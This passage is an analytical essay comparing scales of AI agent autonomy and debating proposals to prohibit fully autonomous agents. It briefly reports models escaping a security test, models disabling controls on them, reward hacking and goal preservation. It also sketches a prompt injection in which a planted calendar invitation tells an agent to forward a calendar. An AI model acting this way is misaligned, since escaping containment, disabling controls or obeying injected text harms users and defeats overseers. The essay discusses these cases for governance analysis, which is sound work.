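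Users and developers can take this decision away from the agent by listing the actions in advance, as the adjustable conditions at level 4 allow. Anthropic gives the example of an agent instructed to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, lists triggers such as blocked network requests, edits outside permitted folders and visits to new websites. A list is easier to check than an agent's judgment, but cruder. Two expenses of sixty dollars would go through without a flag, and an edit inside a permitted folder can still destroy a month's work. The hundred-dollar threshold is also a convention, and its exact value matters much less than having some actions the agent can't take without the user.

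Irreversibility would be a less arbitrary criterion for when an agent should ask for approval. Safin and Balta treat it as a property of the action that depends on the tool and how hard the result is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorizes it. Asking only about irreversible actions would also keep requests rare. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million agent actions and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible.

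But applying this criterion takes judgment too. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that emails incoming documents to the responsible department, and class its emails as reversible, partly because recipients can catch mistakes. Both classifications are reasonable. An agent told to ask before doing anything irreversible would still have to judge which kind of email it was about to send.

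### When the user is another AI

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls on a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. If the medical agent needs approval for a step, the chatbot can give it, so level 4 doesn't guarantee that a person approves an agent's consequential actions.

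Feng and colleagues chose this definition so that the scale could describe teams of agents. They point out, for example, that a team of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign the work, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or debug. A fairly simple way to remove the ambiguity about humans is to state whose involvement a level measures. The medical agent is at level 4 relative to the chatbot, but closer to level 5 relative to the person who asked the question, who can't approve or redirect any of its steps. Safin and Balta reason similarly about whole systems, arguing that a system's effective autonomy rises if another agent takes over a subtask that a human used to handle.

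AI reviewers further complicate these levels because they didn't make the request and so aren't users by this definition. OpenAI calls its AI reviewer "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the agent's permissions do stay the same. But the human who would otherwise have reviewed the agent's actions has moved some way from approver toward observer.

Even a human user may not be the person whose control matters most. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person working with an AI isn't always the one who chose its autonomy level or who bears responsibility for the consequences. A clerk might approve payments all day for an agent that the clerk's employer configured. "Approver" describes the clerk's role correctly, but a regulator would also want to know who can change the agent's settings.

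### One approval away from level 5

Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as generating revenue, as a threshold for risk. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that generates revenue by itself and a level 4 agent that fails to. Such a framework might rate the level 5 agent as less safe, but they write that the two agents carry similar risks if the level 4 agent's user can enable it to succeed "with a simple approval". This admission looks damaging, because the boundary between levels 4 and 5 has the best claim to be a difference in kind, and here it makes little difference to risk.

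The example is a fair criticism of tests that record only whether an agent succeeds unaided, because such tests would miss a danger that needs only one click from the user. It doesn't show that levels 4 and 5 are always equally risky, because it depends on the user clicking. Most users want to make money, so they would plausibly approve that, but they are much less likely to approve emptying a stranger's bank account.

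A simple model shows what the comparison depends on. Let *H*₅ be the expected harm from an agent at level 5. At level 4, suppose that the same agent brings actions responsible for a share *d* of that harm to its user, and that the user's refusals prevent a share *r* of the harm in those actions. If nothing else changes, then

*H*₄ = *H*₅(1 − *dr*).

With *d* and *r* both at 0.9, approval cuts expected harm by 81%. If the user is careless and *r* is 0.1, it cuts expected harm by only 9%. In the revenue example, *r* is close to zero. An agent's level doesn't determine either number, because *d* depends on how well the agent, or a list of triggers, picks out the dangerous actions, and *r* depends on the user's attention and judgment.

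## The case against building fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that full autonomy is too dangerous to give an agent. They posted the paper in February 2025 while working at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and revised it that October without changing the scale or the definition of full autonomy. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Unlike Feng and colleagues' observer level, where the user has no input, this definition doesn't mention users.

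### How much of the program the model controls

The scale's five levels depend on how much of a program's behavior the developer sets in advance and how much a large language model (LLM) decides while the program runs.

| Level | Code pattern | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Nothing in the program's flow | Which functions exist, and when and how they run |
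| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | When each function runs | Which functions exist and how they work |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | How functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Which functions run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | The code itself | Nothing, according to the table |

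Hugging Face's *What are agents?* illustrates these levels with a website that sells surfing trips. A simple processor might display the model's description of a beach. A router lets the model send visitors to a search page or a contact form. With a tool call, the model might choose the weather lookup and fill in the date. A multi-step agent can help a customer who has forgotten a passport and may arrive late, because it can keep checking the weather, the map and the staff's availability until it has an answer. At the top level, the model might write and run a new program that compares every possible arrival date.

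Mitchell and colleagues adapted their scale from one that Hugging Face published with smolagents, its software library for building agents. The version in the documentation describes agency as a continuous spectrum and gives tool calls and multi-step agents the same number of stars, so the number of levels is partly a matter of taste. Its top row includes "code agents", which the documentation recommends because code can express actions more flexibly than the usual lists of tool names and settings.

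Mitchell and colleagues associate higher levels of autonomy with less input from the user and less code from the developer. The two often go together, but the five code patterns show only the second. None of them includes a step where a user approves anything. A developer could add one between the agent's writing code and running it, and the agent would still match the pattern for the highest level even though its user could reject every program. Conversely, a router can switch between two branches all night without supervision.

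### Fourteen values and no harm rates

To find out how autonomy affects people, Mitchell and colleagues searched sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles for statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they might cause. They looked for recurring selling points, grouped the material under 14 values, and considered how the benefits and risks for each value change as autonomy rises.

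"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that greater autonomy brings greater risks related to accuracy, consistency, flexibility, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For example, an agent flexible enough to connect to a bank account and buy things could also drain the account. The paper finds mixed effects for assistiveness, efficiency, relevance and sustainability. Giving an agent more tasks saves more time if it is accurate, but leaves people more errors to find if it is not. The paper's main text and appendix classify equity and humanlikeness differently.

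Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues list seven values that face such risks: accuracy, consistency, equity, humanlikeness, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. Some of these values also have risks that grow with autonomy. A model that invents facts does so even as a simple processor, where a person can check the output, but a more autonomous agent can act on the invented facts before anyone notices.

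Mitchell and colleagues write that their analysis "reveals" that risk increases with autonomy. The analysis consists of arguments, many of them plausible, about what could go wrong. They did not measure how often agents at any level cause harm or compare the same agent at two levels, so their arguments can't establish that risk jumps at any particular boundary.

The appendix describes the risks to each value at each level, and some of its entries fit the proposed prohibition badly. According to the safety entry for multi-step agents, "complex interaction risks become impossible to predict or prevent". Taken literally, that is a reason to stop one level earlier. It is probably an exaggeration, since developers can test multi-step agents and remove dangerous functions. Some of the alarming entries for the top level, such as "unrestricted data access", describe risks that come from leaving an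 agent unrestricted, not from its ability to write code.

### From rising risk to a prohibition

The argument for the prohibition has roughly these steps:

1. The more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. An agent with complete freedom to create and run code can override human control.
3. An agent that overrides human control could cause some of the worst harms, including deaths.
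4. Fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit that would justify this, and agents under some human control offer a better balance.
5. Therefore nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Most of the paper's analysis supports step 1, but step 1 doesn't establish where to stop. If risk rises at every level, someone who cared only about risk would build only simple processors. Someone who also cares about benefits would choose the level *a* at which *B*(*a*) − *R*(*a*), benefit minus risk, is greatest. Suppose the benefits of the five levels are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and the risks are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7. Risk rises at every level, and most at the last one, yet the top level is the best choice, with a net value of 8. If the last risk is 12 instead of 7, moving to the top level adds more risk than benefit, and the multi-step agent is best.

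Step 4 is meant to settle this, but the appendix lists benefits for the top level too, such as complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate change. Agents under some human control might deliver the same benefits, but Mitchell and colleagues don't compare the two. So the case for drawing the line at the top level depends mostly on step 2, which, if correct, would make that boundary different in kind from the others.

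The same researchers put step 2 more strongly a month earlier. In Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), they wrote that agents able to write and run code beyond the options the developer controls "will be endowed with the ability to override all human control". The later paper refers only to the "potential" to override human control.

### Writing code inside limits

A chatbot that writes and runs three lines of Python to average a column of figures has created and executed new code. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex routinely do far more. If creating and running code is enough for full autonomy, developers have already built fully autonomous agents, and most of those agents can't override all human control. A program can do only what its computer allows. For example, an agent on a machine with no network connection can't email anyone, whatever code it writes.

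Hugging Face's own library, smolagents, lets an agent write new code within predefined constraints. The company's *Secure code execution* explains that smolagents runs a model's Python code through a special interpreter, one operation at a time. The interpreter blocks outside modules unless the user has authorized them, rejects any operation that its developers haven't defined, and stops programs that run for too many steps.

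Mitchell seems to accept agents of this sort. In All Tech Is Human's interview *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, she praised smolagents for using a sandbox, a closed-off environment where code can run without affecting the rest of the computer. She gave Manus, an agent that the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect had marketed as fully autonomous, as an example of what worried her. The definition therefore depends mostly on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". The table's top row omits that phrase, so it covers many agents that the prohibition presumably doesn't.

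If the constraints matter more than the code, the top level is not simply a step up from the multi-step agent. Suppose a developer gives a multi-step agent a function that runs any terminal command. This is a single predefined tool, but the agent can put a whole program into the command, so it has the same freedom as a code agent on that machine, even though the developer decided which functions exist.

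A boundary based on constraints has a better claim to be principled. If an agent can get past every limit people set, people have lost a form of control they had before. But most cases are less extreme, and an assessor can't tell from the code pattern how strong a sandbox is. It is also unclear whether "beyond predefined constraints" refers to what the developer permits or to what the agent can do in practice.

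These two readings can give different answers about the same system. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that OpenAI models broke out of a security test that July and attacked Hugging Face. A ban on agents designed without constraints wouldn't obviously have covered these models, because they were supposed to stay inside the test environment. A ban on agents that can break their constraints would have covered them, but OpenAI would have needed to know in advance that its models could get out in order to comply.

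Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing the agents in this incident as "rogue" or "autonomous" because these words draw attention away from the company's design and management decisions. This is a fair warning, especially about the second reading. Although a developer can't choose all of an agent's capabilities, it chooses where to run the agent and how carefully to test the barriers meant to contain it.

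### What developers can check in advance

Mitchell and colleagues argue more carefully for the code boundary when they discuss security. They point out that at the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can build in protections such as blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

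Developers still can't foresee everything a multi-step agent will do. An agent that chooses among 20 functions at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, and harmless steps can combine in harmful ways. But the developer can inspect the 20 functions, and if none of them can send data out, alone or together, no sequence can. If an agent can write and run any code, there is no such list to inspect, so the developer has to rely on the environment to limit what the agent can do.

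Hugging Face's documentation gives good evidence that this is harder. A module for generating random numbers looks harmless but also gives access to the operating system, so a user who authorized it might have unknowingly given the agent that access. The smolagents interpreter blocks this, but if the user authorizes a common image-processing package, the agent can still save thousands of pictures until the hard drive is full. The documentation warns that no solution will be completely safe and recommends that anyone who wants to be careful run the code in an isolated environment, away from their own computer.

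In such an environment, a developer can cut off the network for every program at once, without reading any of them. That restores much of the protection that the list of functions provided, as long as the isolation holds. Developers can control what goes into an agent with fixed functions, but with a code-writing agent they mainly control its environment. The argument is therefore a decent reason to require stronger isolation for agents that write code. It would justify a prohibition only if isolation often fails in ways nobody can fix, or if a single failure would do so much harm that no isolation is good enough.

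### The false alarm about Soviet missiles

In their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

The paper's date and footnote may both be right. The footnote cites a news article about a 1979 scare, but the article's headline refers to "several" close calls, and there were separate incidents in 1979 and 1980. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip generated false reports of missiles. The year makes no difference to the argument, since people caught the error both times.

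More importantly, the warning computers couldn't launch anything. They displayed information for people to act on, which would put them near the bottom of the five-level scale. The real danger would have been connecting them to the missiles, which a single if/else line could do. A router with a launch command on one branch would be far more dangerous than an agent that can write any code on an isolated computer. The example is a strong argument for requiring human approval before a fallible machine can take a catastrophic action, but that rule depends on what the machine can affect and would apply at every level of the scale.

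### Agents that set their own goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, July 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but defines full autonomy differently. It uses three levels that Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. At level 1, a system achieves objectives that someone has set for it. At level 2, it can adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it can develop its own objectives. The paper calls an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 without responsible human oversight.

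So the two papers would prohibit different agents. An agent that writes unrestricted code to finish a task its user gave it is fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues but not for Adewumi and colleagues. An agent that chose its own goals without oversight, but could use only a fixed set of functions, would be fully autonomous only for Adewumi and colleagues.

Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments. Seven mainly concern misaligned values. For example, a system may earn a high score in training in a way its developers didn't intend, or leave out part of its reasoning when it explains an answer. The most relevant evidence they cite is probably a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models tried to disable controls on them after being strongly prompted to pursue a goal. The other arguments include existential risk, security flaws, job losses and people's tendency to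 trust AI blindly.

Some of the evidence has little to do with autonomy. The OECD's count of AI incidents in the news stayed below 100 for about seven years and then, from February 2023, rose to over 600. But far more people started using AI after ChatGPT came out, and the count doesn't separate systems that set their own goals from those that don't. The paper's appendix of 15 cases includes a hacked vacuum cleaner and a Swedish political party's AI service that sent greetings to Hitler, and neither case required the system to choose its own goal.

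The definition also makes the conclusion easier to accept than it first appears. If full autonomy includes a lack of responsible oversight, the claim that AI must not be fully autonomous is close to the claim that AI needs responsible oversight. Few people would disagree with that, but they might disagree about what counts as responsible, which Adewumi and colleagues leave to developers and others in each field. They also hold that a level 2 autonomous weapon without such oversight is enough of an existential threat. If so, the danger begins below the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and oversight matters more than who sets the goals.

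### The case for full autonomy

Both papers discuss people who want fully autonomous AI. One of their reasons is that requiring people to check an AI's work slows it down, which delays the benefits to society. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their autonomy. That would be a real harm, but it doesn't answer the argument about speed.

The argument from speed is stronger when an agent has no time to ask for approval. A spacecraft near Mars may have to wait more than half an hour for a reply from Earth, which is too long if it needs approval to avoid a hazard. But it can run on code that engineers wrote and tested years before. It needs to act without approval, which Mitchell and colleagues' definition allows, but it doesn't need the freedom to write any code whatsoever. The same is probably true of many of the best examples of useful autonomy.

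Others hope that AI could compensate for human error and irrationality, or that AGI could help end hunger and stop climate change. Some also think that AGI would be fully autonomous by its nature, so opposing full autonomy would mean opposing AGI. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone builds it. The two sides disagree partly about whether people could still choose to keep control over a system that capable. DeepMind assumes that they could, since under its levels a company could choose to offer an AGI only as a consultant.

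There is also a moral case for autonomous weapons. Adewumi and colleagues report that in 2022 Erich Riesen defended their use, provided they reliably obey the laws of war. If a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws of war he means or how anyone could check the weapon's reliability. Their objection doesn't refute Riesen's conditional claim, but it is a good reason not to act on that claim yet.

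John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim make a more philosophical argument, based on Immanuel Kant's view that to be autonomous is to act on universal moral principles rather than on desires. On this view, a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues point out that humans are autonomous and often behave badly. A Kantian could answer that people aren't acting autonomously when they behave badly. But then the argument is useless to a developer, who would have to know that a machine would behave ethically before calling it autonomous.

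Still others think full autonomy is impossible, at least if it means choosing one's own final goals. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it adopted another. Adewumi and colleagues instead side with the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who regards the ability to reconsider one's goals as a mark of intelligence. If the skeptics are right, there is no need to prohibit level 3 agents, but an agent with one fixed goal could still write dangerous code to achieve it.

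*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) responds to Mitchell and colleagues. It accepts that their concerns are genuine, but defends agents that act only within the scope a user has delegated, with verified credentials and a duty to serve that user's interests. It adds that, given the progress and investment so far, the question is no longer quite whether to build agents but whether a few large platforms should control access to them. Investment makes agents more likely to be built, but it doesn't make them safer. The limits on scope are a better answer, though accepting them concedes much of the original point, because an agent confined to a delegated scope operates within predefined constraints.

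*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues more narrowly that it is premature to deploy fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings. This objection could eventually stop applying if agents become more reliable. Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit because they think some of their arguments will always hold, and Mitchell and colleagues hold that humans should "always" keep some control. For them, a good safety record would not be enough to justify giving up that control.

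## The case for several separate scales instead of one

Mitchell and colleagues' scale ranks a router below an agent that writes code, even if the router can launch missiles and the agent is confined to an isolated computer. Some researchers think any single scale will produce mismatches like this, because each level combines properties that vary independently. If so, the boundaries between levels can't be principled, since they don't mark a change in any single property. Researchers who study how people work with machines first raised this objection before AI agents existed, against scales derived from Sheridan and Verplank's.

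### Drones, rovers and elevators

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, urged the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers because they focused on the computer instead of on what the computer and its operator could do together.

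The board's main argument was that a mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time. A drone might fly between waypoints by itself while a person decides what to photograph, so the drone is at two levels at once. The board wanted designers to record instead who performs each function, in each phase of the mission and at each rank of command. Designers could keep the levels by attaching them to functions, much as SAE attaches them to features of a car, but this would give the drone a list of levels instead of one, which is most of what the board wanted.

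The board was advising people who build and buy military systems, and it thought they used autonomy too little. It also worried that talk of levels added to fears of machines acting without limits. Its verdict is therefore good evidence that levels make poor design plans, but weaker evidence about whether they could help a regulator.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) took up the board's criticism and distinguished two meanings of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and the other is self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so serious. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than it can handle.

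If autonomy has two components, we can't always rank machines by it. Suppose each machine has a pair of scores (*s*, *d*), for self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A machine at (4, 3) is more autonomous than one at (2, 1), but we can't rank (5, 2) against (2, 5) until someone decides how much each component counts. This is a serious problem for scales that mix the two. Feng and colleagues' scale mostly avoids it because it grades only the user's involvement, whereas self-sufficiency is close to capability.

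Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that even automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. Elevators and cameras are highly automated, but their users consider themselves in control. A surgical robot can give a surgeon finer control than bare hands would. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene, a piano has low automation and high human control, and a land mine is low on both.

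The elevator works as an example because the passenger picks the floor while the machine runs the motor, brakes and doors. On any one of these decisions, though, more control for the machine means less for the passenger. Shneiderman's examples therefore count against grading a whole machine on a single scale, but not against Sheridan and Verplank's original table, which grades one decision at a time.

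In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had given pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines dropped the hierarchy after trying it, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in combinations that have no single order. The revised policies let pilots choose whichever combination suits the situation.

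### Four dimensions for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without external direction or control. (Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision instead.)
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the environment, which is close to reach but also depends on the agent's skill.
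- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit.
- **Generality** runs from no tasks at all to every cognitive task a human can do.

They adapted the autonomy grades from SAE's levels. The "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group.

| Grade | Name | What the system can do | What the principal does |
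|---|---|---|---|
| A.0 | No autonomy | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 | Restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 | Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Intermediate | Most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | High | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for other circumstances |
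| A.5 | Full | All tasks | Nothing, as there is no oversight or control |

Their best evidence for keeping the dimensions separate is a pair of systems with the same autonomy level, A.3: AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that they assess with access to tools. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, while Claude gets 3, 4 and 3. A Waymo car is above Claude on autonomy and efficacy and below it on generality. Grades for four systems, assigned by judgment, are enough to show that a system's level on one dimension doesn't fix its levels on the others, but not how often the levels differ.

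The autonomy grades still combine how many tasks the system can do with how closely someone oversees it. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent does one task, which suggests A.1, but does it all day unsupervised, which suggests A.5.

Efficacy also combines two scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's impact as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and its environment as simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. If we number each set of grades 1 to 3, every entry in their matrix equals impact plus environment minus 1, except that an agent that can only observe always gets 0. Complete control of a simulated world therefore gets the same score, 3, as a slight effect on the physical one. Adding ranks like this treats the steps between grades as equal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that the weightings are rough and may need adjusting.

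### Permission, reach and six axes

*Separating Capability from Permission*, a 2026 proposal by researchers at ExxonMobil, has one scale for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and another for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). An agent's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so an agent at C3 can have at most A3. The assessor then decides whether the risk is acceptable and considers lower permission levels if it isn't. An agent that would be too risky even at A1, where a person invokes it for each task, needs redesigning.

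Safin and Balta pair the five user roles with five levels of reach. A level 1 agent can only reason about material someone gives it, and a level 2 agent can use safe local tools. Level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources, level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has high autonomy, but they consider it workable even under strict rules because it can't alter any official record.

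*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compares agent platforms on six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, autonomy together with human control, and deployment. All eight platforms had different profiles, but this is a weak test, since six axes with only two categories each would allow 64 profiles. The axes also aren't fully independent, because Li and colleagues found execution and architecture strongly linked. Since the profiles describe platforms, two agents built on the same platform could share a profile and still differ greatly in risk.

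Liu and colleagues keep the user-role levels in their ARC scheme but add twelve scores, each from 1 to 3, for properties such as action authority, data sensitivity and memory. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any of these or is at user-role level 5. High-risk agents may need outside validation and approval from the company's board, while documentation, logs and basic human oversight may be enough for low-risk ones.

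### Whether an action can be undone

Scales that grade only human involvement leave out reversibility, which Safin and Balta treat as a property of the action rather than of whoever approves it. For example, a manager's signature on a payment doesn't make the money any easier to get back.

Suppose an agent carries out a wrong action with probability *q*, the action costs *L* if nobody undoes it, and people can recover a share *u* of the loss. The expected loss is *qL*(1 − *u*). For a $10,000 payment with a 10% chance of error and no recovery, the expected loss is $1,000. An approver who catches nine errors in ten cuts *q* to 1% and the expected loss to $100. Making 90% of the money recoverable also cuts the expected loss to $100, but mistakes are then ten times as common as with the approver, and each costs $1,000 instead of $10,000. The difference matters to a small firm that might survive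 losing $1,000 but not $10,000.

The scales aren't fully separate. How hard an action is to undo often depends on how soon someone notices the mistake, which depends on oversight. Designers can also split an action in two. For example, an agent can draft a case note, which is easy to undo, and leave an official to submit it, which is hard to undo.

*Separating Capability from Permission* deliberately puts reversibility back into its permission scale. At A3, an agent may act if a person approves, people can reverse the action, or there is another way to limit the damage. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository can qualify as reversible, unlike an agent that controls a chemical process. This is a sensible rule for granting permission, but an outsider can't tell from the A3 label alone which of the three protections is in place.

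### A calendar agent and a payments agent

Two office agents built on the same model could both be at user-role level 4. One has read-only access to a calendar. Each morning it sends its user a list of clashes, and it asks for approval before opening any entry marked private. The other matches invoices to orders and pays them, asking for approval before each payment. Applying the published definitions gives roughly these scores.

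| Scale | Calendar agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (1–5) | 4, approver | 4, approver |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy (0–5) | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy (0–5) | 0 or 2 | About 3 |
| Goal complexity (0–5) | 2 | 2 |
| Generality (0–5) | 3 | 3 |
| ExxonMobil: capability (C1–C5) | C3 | C3 |
| Permission needed (A1–A5) | A2, advice only | A3, acts under supervision |
| Safin and Balta: reach (1–5) | 3, read-only | 5, costly to undo |
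| ARC: action authority (1–3) | 1 | 3 |
| ARC: reversibility (1–3) | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| ARC: overall risk | Medium | High |

The user-role level doesn't distinguish these agents, and neither do autonomy, goal complexity, generality or capability. The agents differ almost entirely in what they can affect, which is a strong reason not to give a regulator only the user-role level.

The efficacy scores are not certain. The calendar agent only observes, which scores 0, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 because its answers influence people, and a list of calendar clashes might influence people too. An online payment needs no human go-between and moves no physical object, so it fits neither the mediated nor the physical environment. The closest precedent is Claude with tools, which they gave a 3.

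Read-only access isn't always harmless either. Li and colleagues describe a dangerous combination of private data, content from untrusted sources, and a way to communicate with or act on the outside world. The calendar agent already has the first two, since strangers can send invitations. If its owner also lets it send email, a malicious invitation could instruct it to forward the whole calendar, and that disclosure can't be undone. An assessor who scored each axis separately, without considering how they combine, could miss this danger.

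### The boundaries come back

Defenders of a single scale can reply that every new axis needs its own cut-offs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring impact, meaning how much an agent can influence its surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their cut-offs, 0.33 and 0.67, simply divide the range into thirds. The ExxonMobil researchers concede that the line between perception and reasoning, which helps separate C1 from C2, is blurred. When a car's software spots an object and works out whether the car will hit it, it is hard to say where perception ends and reasoning begins. Safin and Balta's line between what is easy to undo and what is hard to undo is also a matter of degree.

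Splitting the scale produces more conventional boundaries, but it also exposes some that have a better claim to be principled. An agent that can't write to a database can't corrupt it, however badly it reasons, and the first write permission removes that guarantee. The user-role scale can't show this boundary, because agents on both sides can be at level 4.

The other half of the reply is that someone must eventually decide what to do about an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales allow 1,296 profiles (6⁴), while a regulator may have only three answers: allow the agent, allow it with conditions, or refuse. Any rule that assigns an answer to each profile draws boundaries between profiles. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are critics of levels, raise a related concern that multiplying hierarchies could lead to a separate description of every system and no general guidance.

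ARC shows how much an agent's risk tier depends on the rule for combining scores. Liu and colleagues write that averaging the twelve scores helps to separate medium from low risk. Under their stated rule it never does, because an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, and then the average is always 1. In effect, the highest single score decides the tier, apart from the rule for level 5. They defend this by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. That is a reasonable way to avoid overlooking dangers, but long-term memory also scores 3, so the calendar agent would join the payments agent in the high-risk tier if it remembered its user's preferences from month to month.

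Under this rule, a disagreement about one cut-off on one axis can also change an agent's risk tier. Liu and colleagues' illustrative transaction agent executes purchases and payments, but they give it 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory agents. Their rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and that score would move the agent from medium risk to high. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

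Separate scales don't get rid of arbitrary lines, but scoring an agent on each scale and combining the scores at the end keeps information that a single level loses. A company can see from the separate scores that removing the payment tool would lower its agent's risk tier and that adding another approval step wouldn't. A hospital and a bank can also apply different rules to the same scores, which neither could recover from a single rating such as "level 4".

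But the critics' conclusion is too strong. If autonomy and reach vary independently, an autonomy level can't stand in for overall risk, but a boundary on a scale that measures one thing can still be principled. An approver, unlike an observer, can refuse a single action, whether the agent reads calendars or pays invoices. The bundling objection is stronger against scales whose levels mix several conditions, such as DeepMind's scale and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own autonomy scale.

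## The case for keeping lines that are partly conventional

A regulator can keep a boundary even if it is conventional. Speed limits are conventional too, but most people would still rather have them than let drivers decide for themselves what is too fast. Some boundaries between autonomy levels may be worth keeping for similar reasons, even if neither risk nor oversight changes much from one level to the next.

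### Why armies stop at rivers

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a book about bargaining and war first published in 1960, explains how an arbitrary line can hold. In one of its informal experiments, two people who can't communicate command opposing armies on the same map, which shows a river. Each draws a line for their troops to occupy, and the armies fight if the lines overlap or leave a real gap. More than 60% of the people on each side drew their line exactly along the river. Fifteen people who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have prevented a battle.

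The river worked as a line because there was only one river, even though it wasn't the fairest line. There were several roads, so "along the road" leaves open which road. Options like the river are called focal points, and people choose them because they expect others to choose them too.

Schelling thinks focal points also matter when people can talk. Someone who lowers their demand from 60% of a sum to 50% can plausibly stop there. If they then drop to 49%, the other side will expect further concessions, because nothing distinguishes 49% from 48%. A focal point may have little else in its favor, but whoever defends it can at least argue that there is no other obvious place to stop.

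In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using poison gas against each other in battle, under what Schelling regards as a largely tacit agreement. They could have tried to allow gas only against soldiers, or only in defense, and some such limit might have been more impartial. But allowing some gas raises questions about how much and where, which a rule of no gas avoids. Schelling makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, writing that "what makes atomic weapons different is a powerful tradition that they are different." By the late 1950s some were small enough to use much like artillery, so their physical effects no longer clearly set them apart.

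A convention can create a difference in risk that wasn't there when people adopted it, which complicates the contrast between principled and conventional boundaries. If only the size of the explosion mattered, people could have drawn the line somewhere other than between nuclear and non-nuclear shells. But firing a small nuclear shell would still be much more dangerous than firing a large non-nuclear one, because the enemy might conclude that no other limit would hold either.

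AI companies are in a somewhat similar position if each would prefer to keep people in control of its agents but fears that its competitors won't. An understanding that agents never make payments without approval would be easier to maintain than an understanding that they rarely do. The analogy is weaker once a government can publish a limit and fine companies that exceed it, because everyone then knows where the line is, even if it is in an odd place. Focal points matter most among governments, and among companies before there is a law.

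### Rules, standards and a chicken coop

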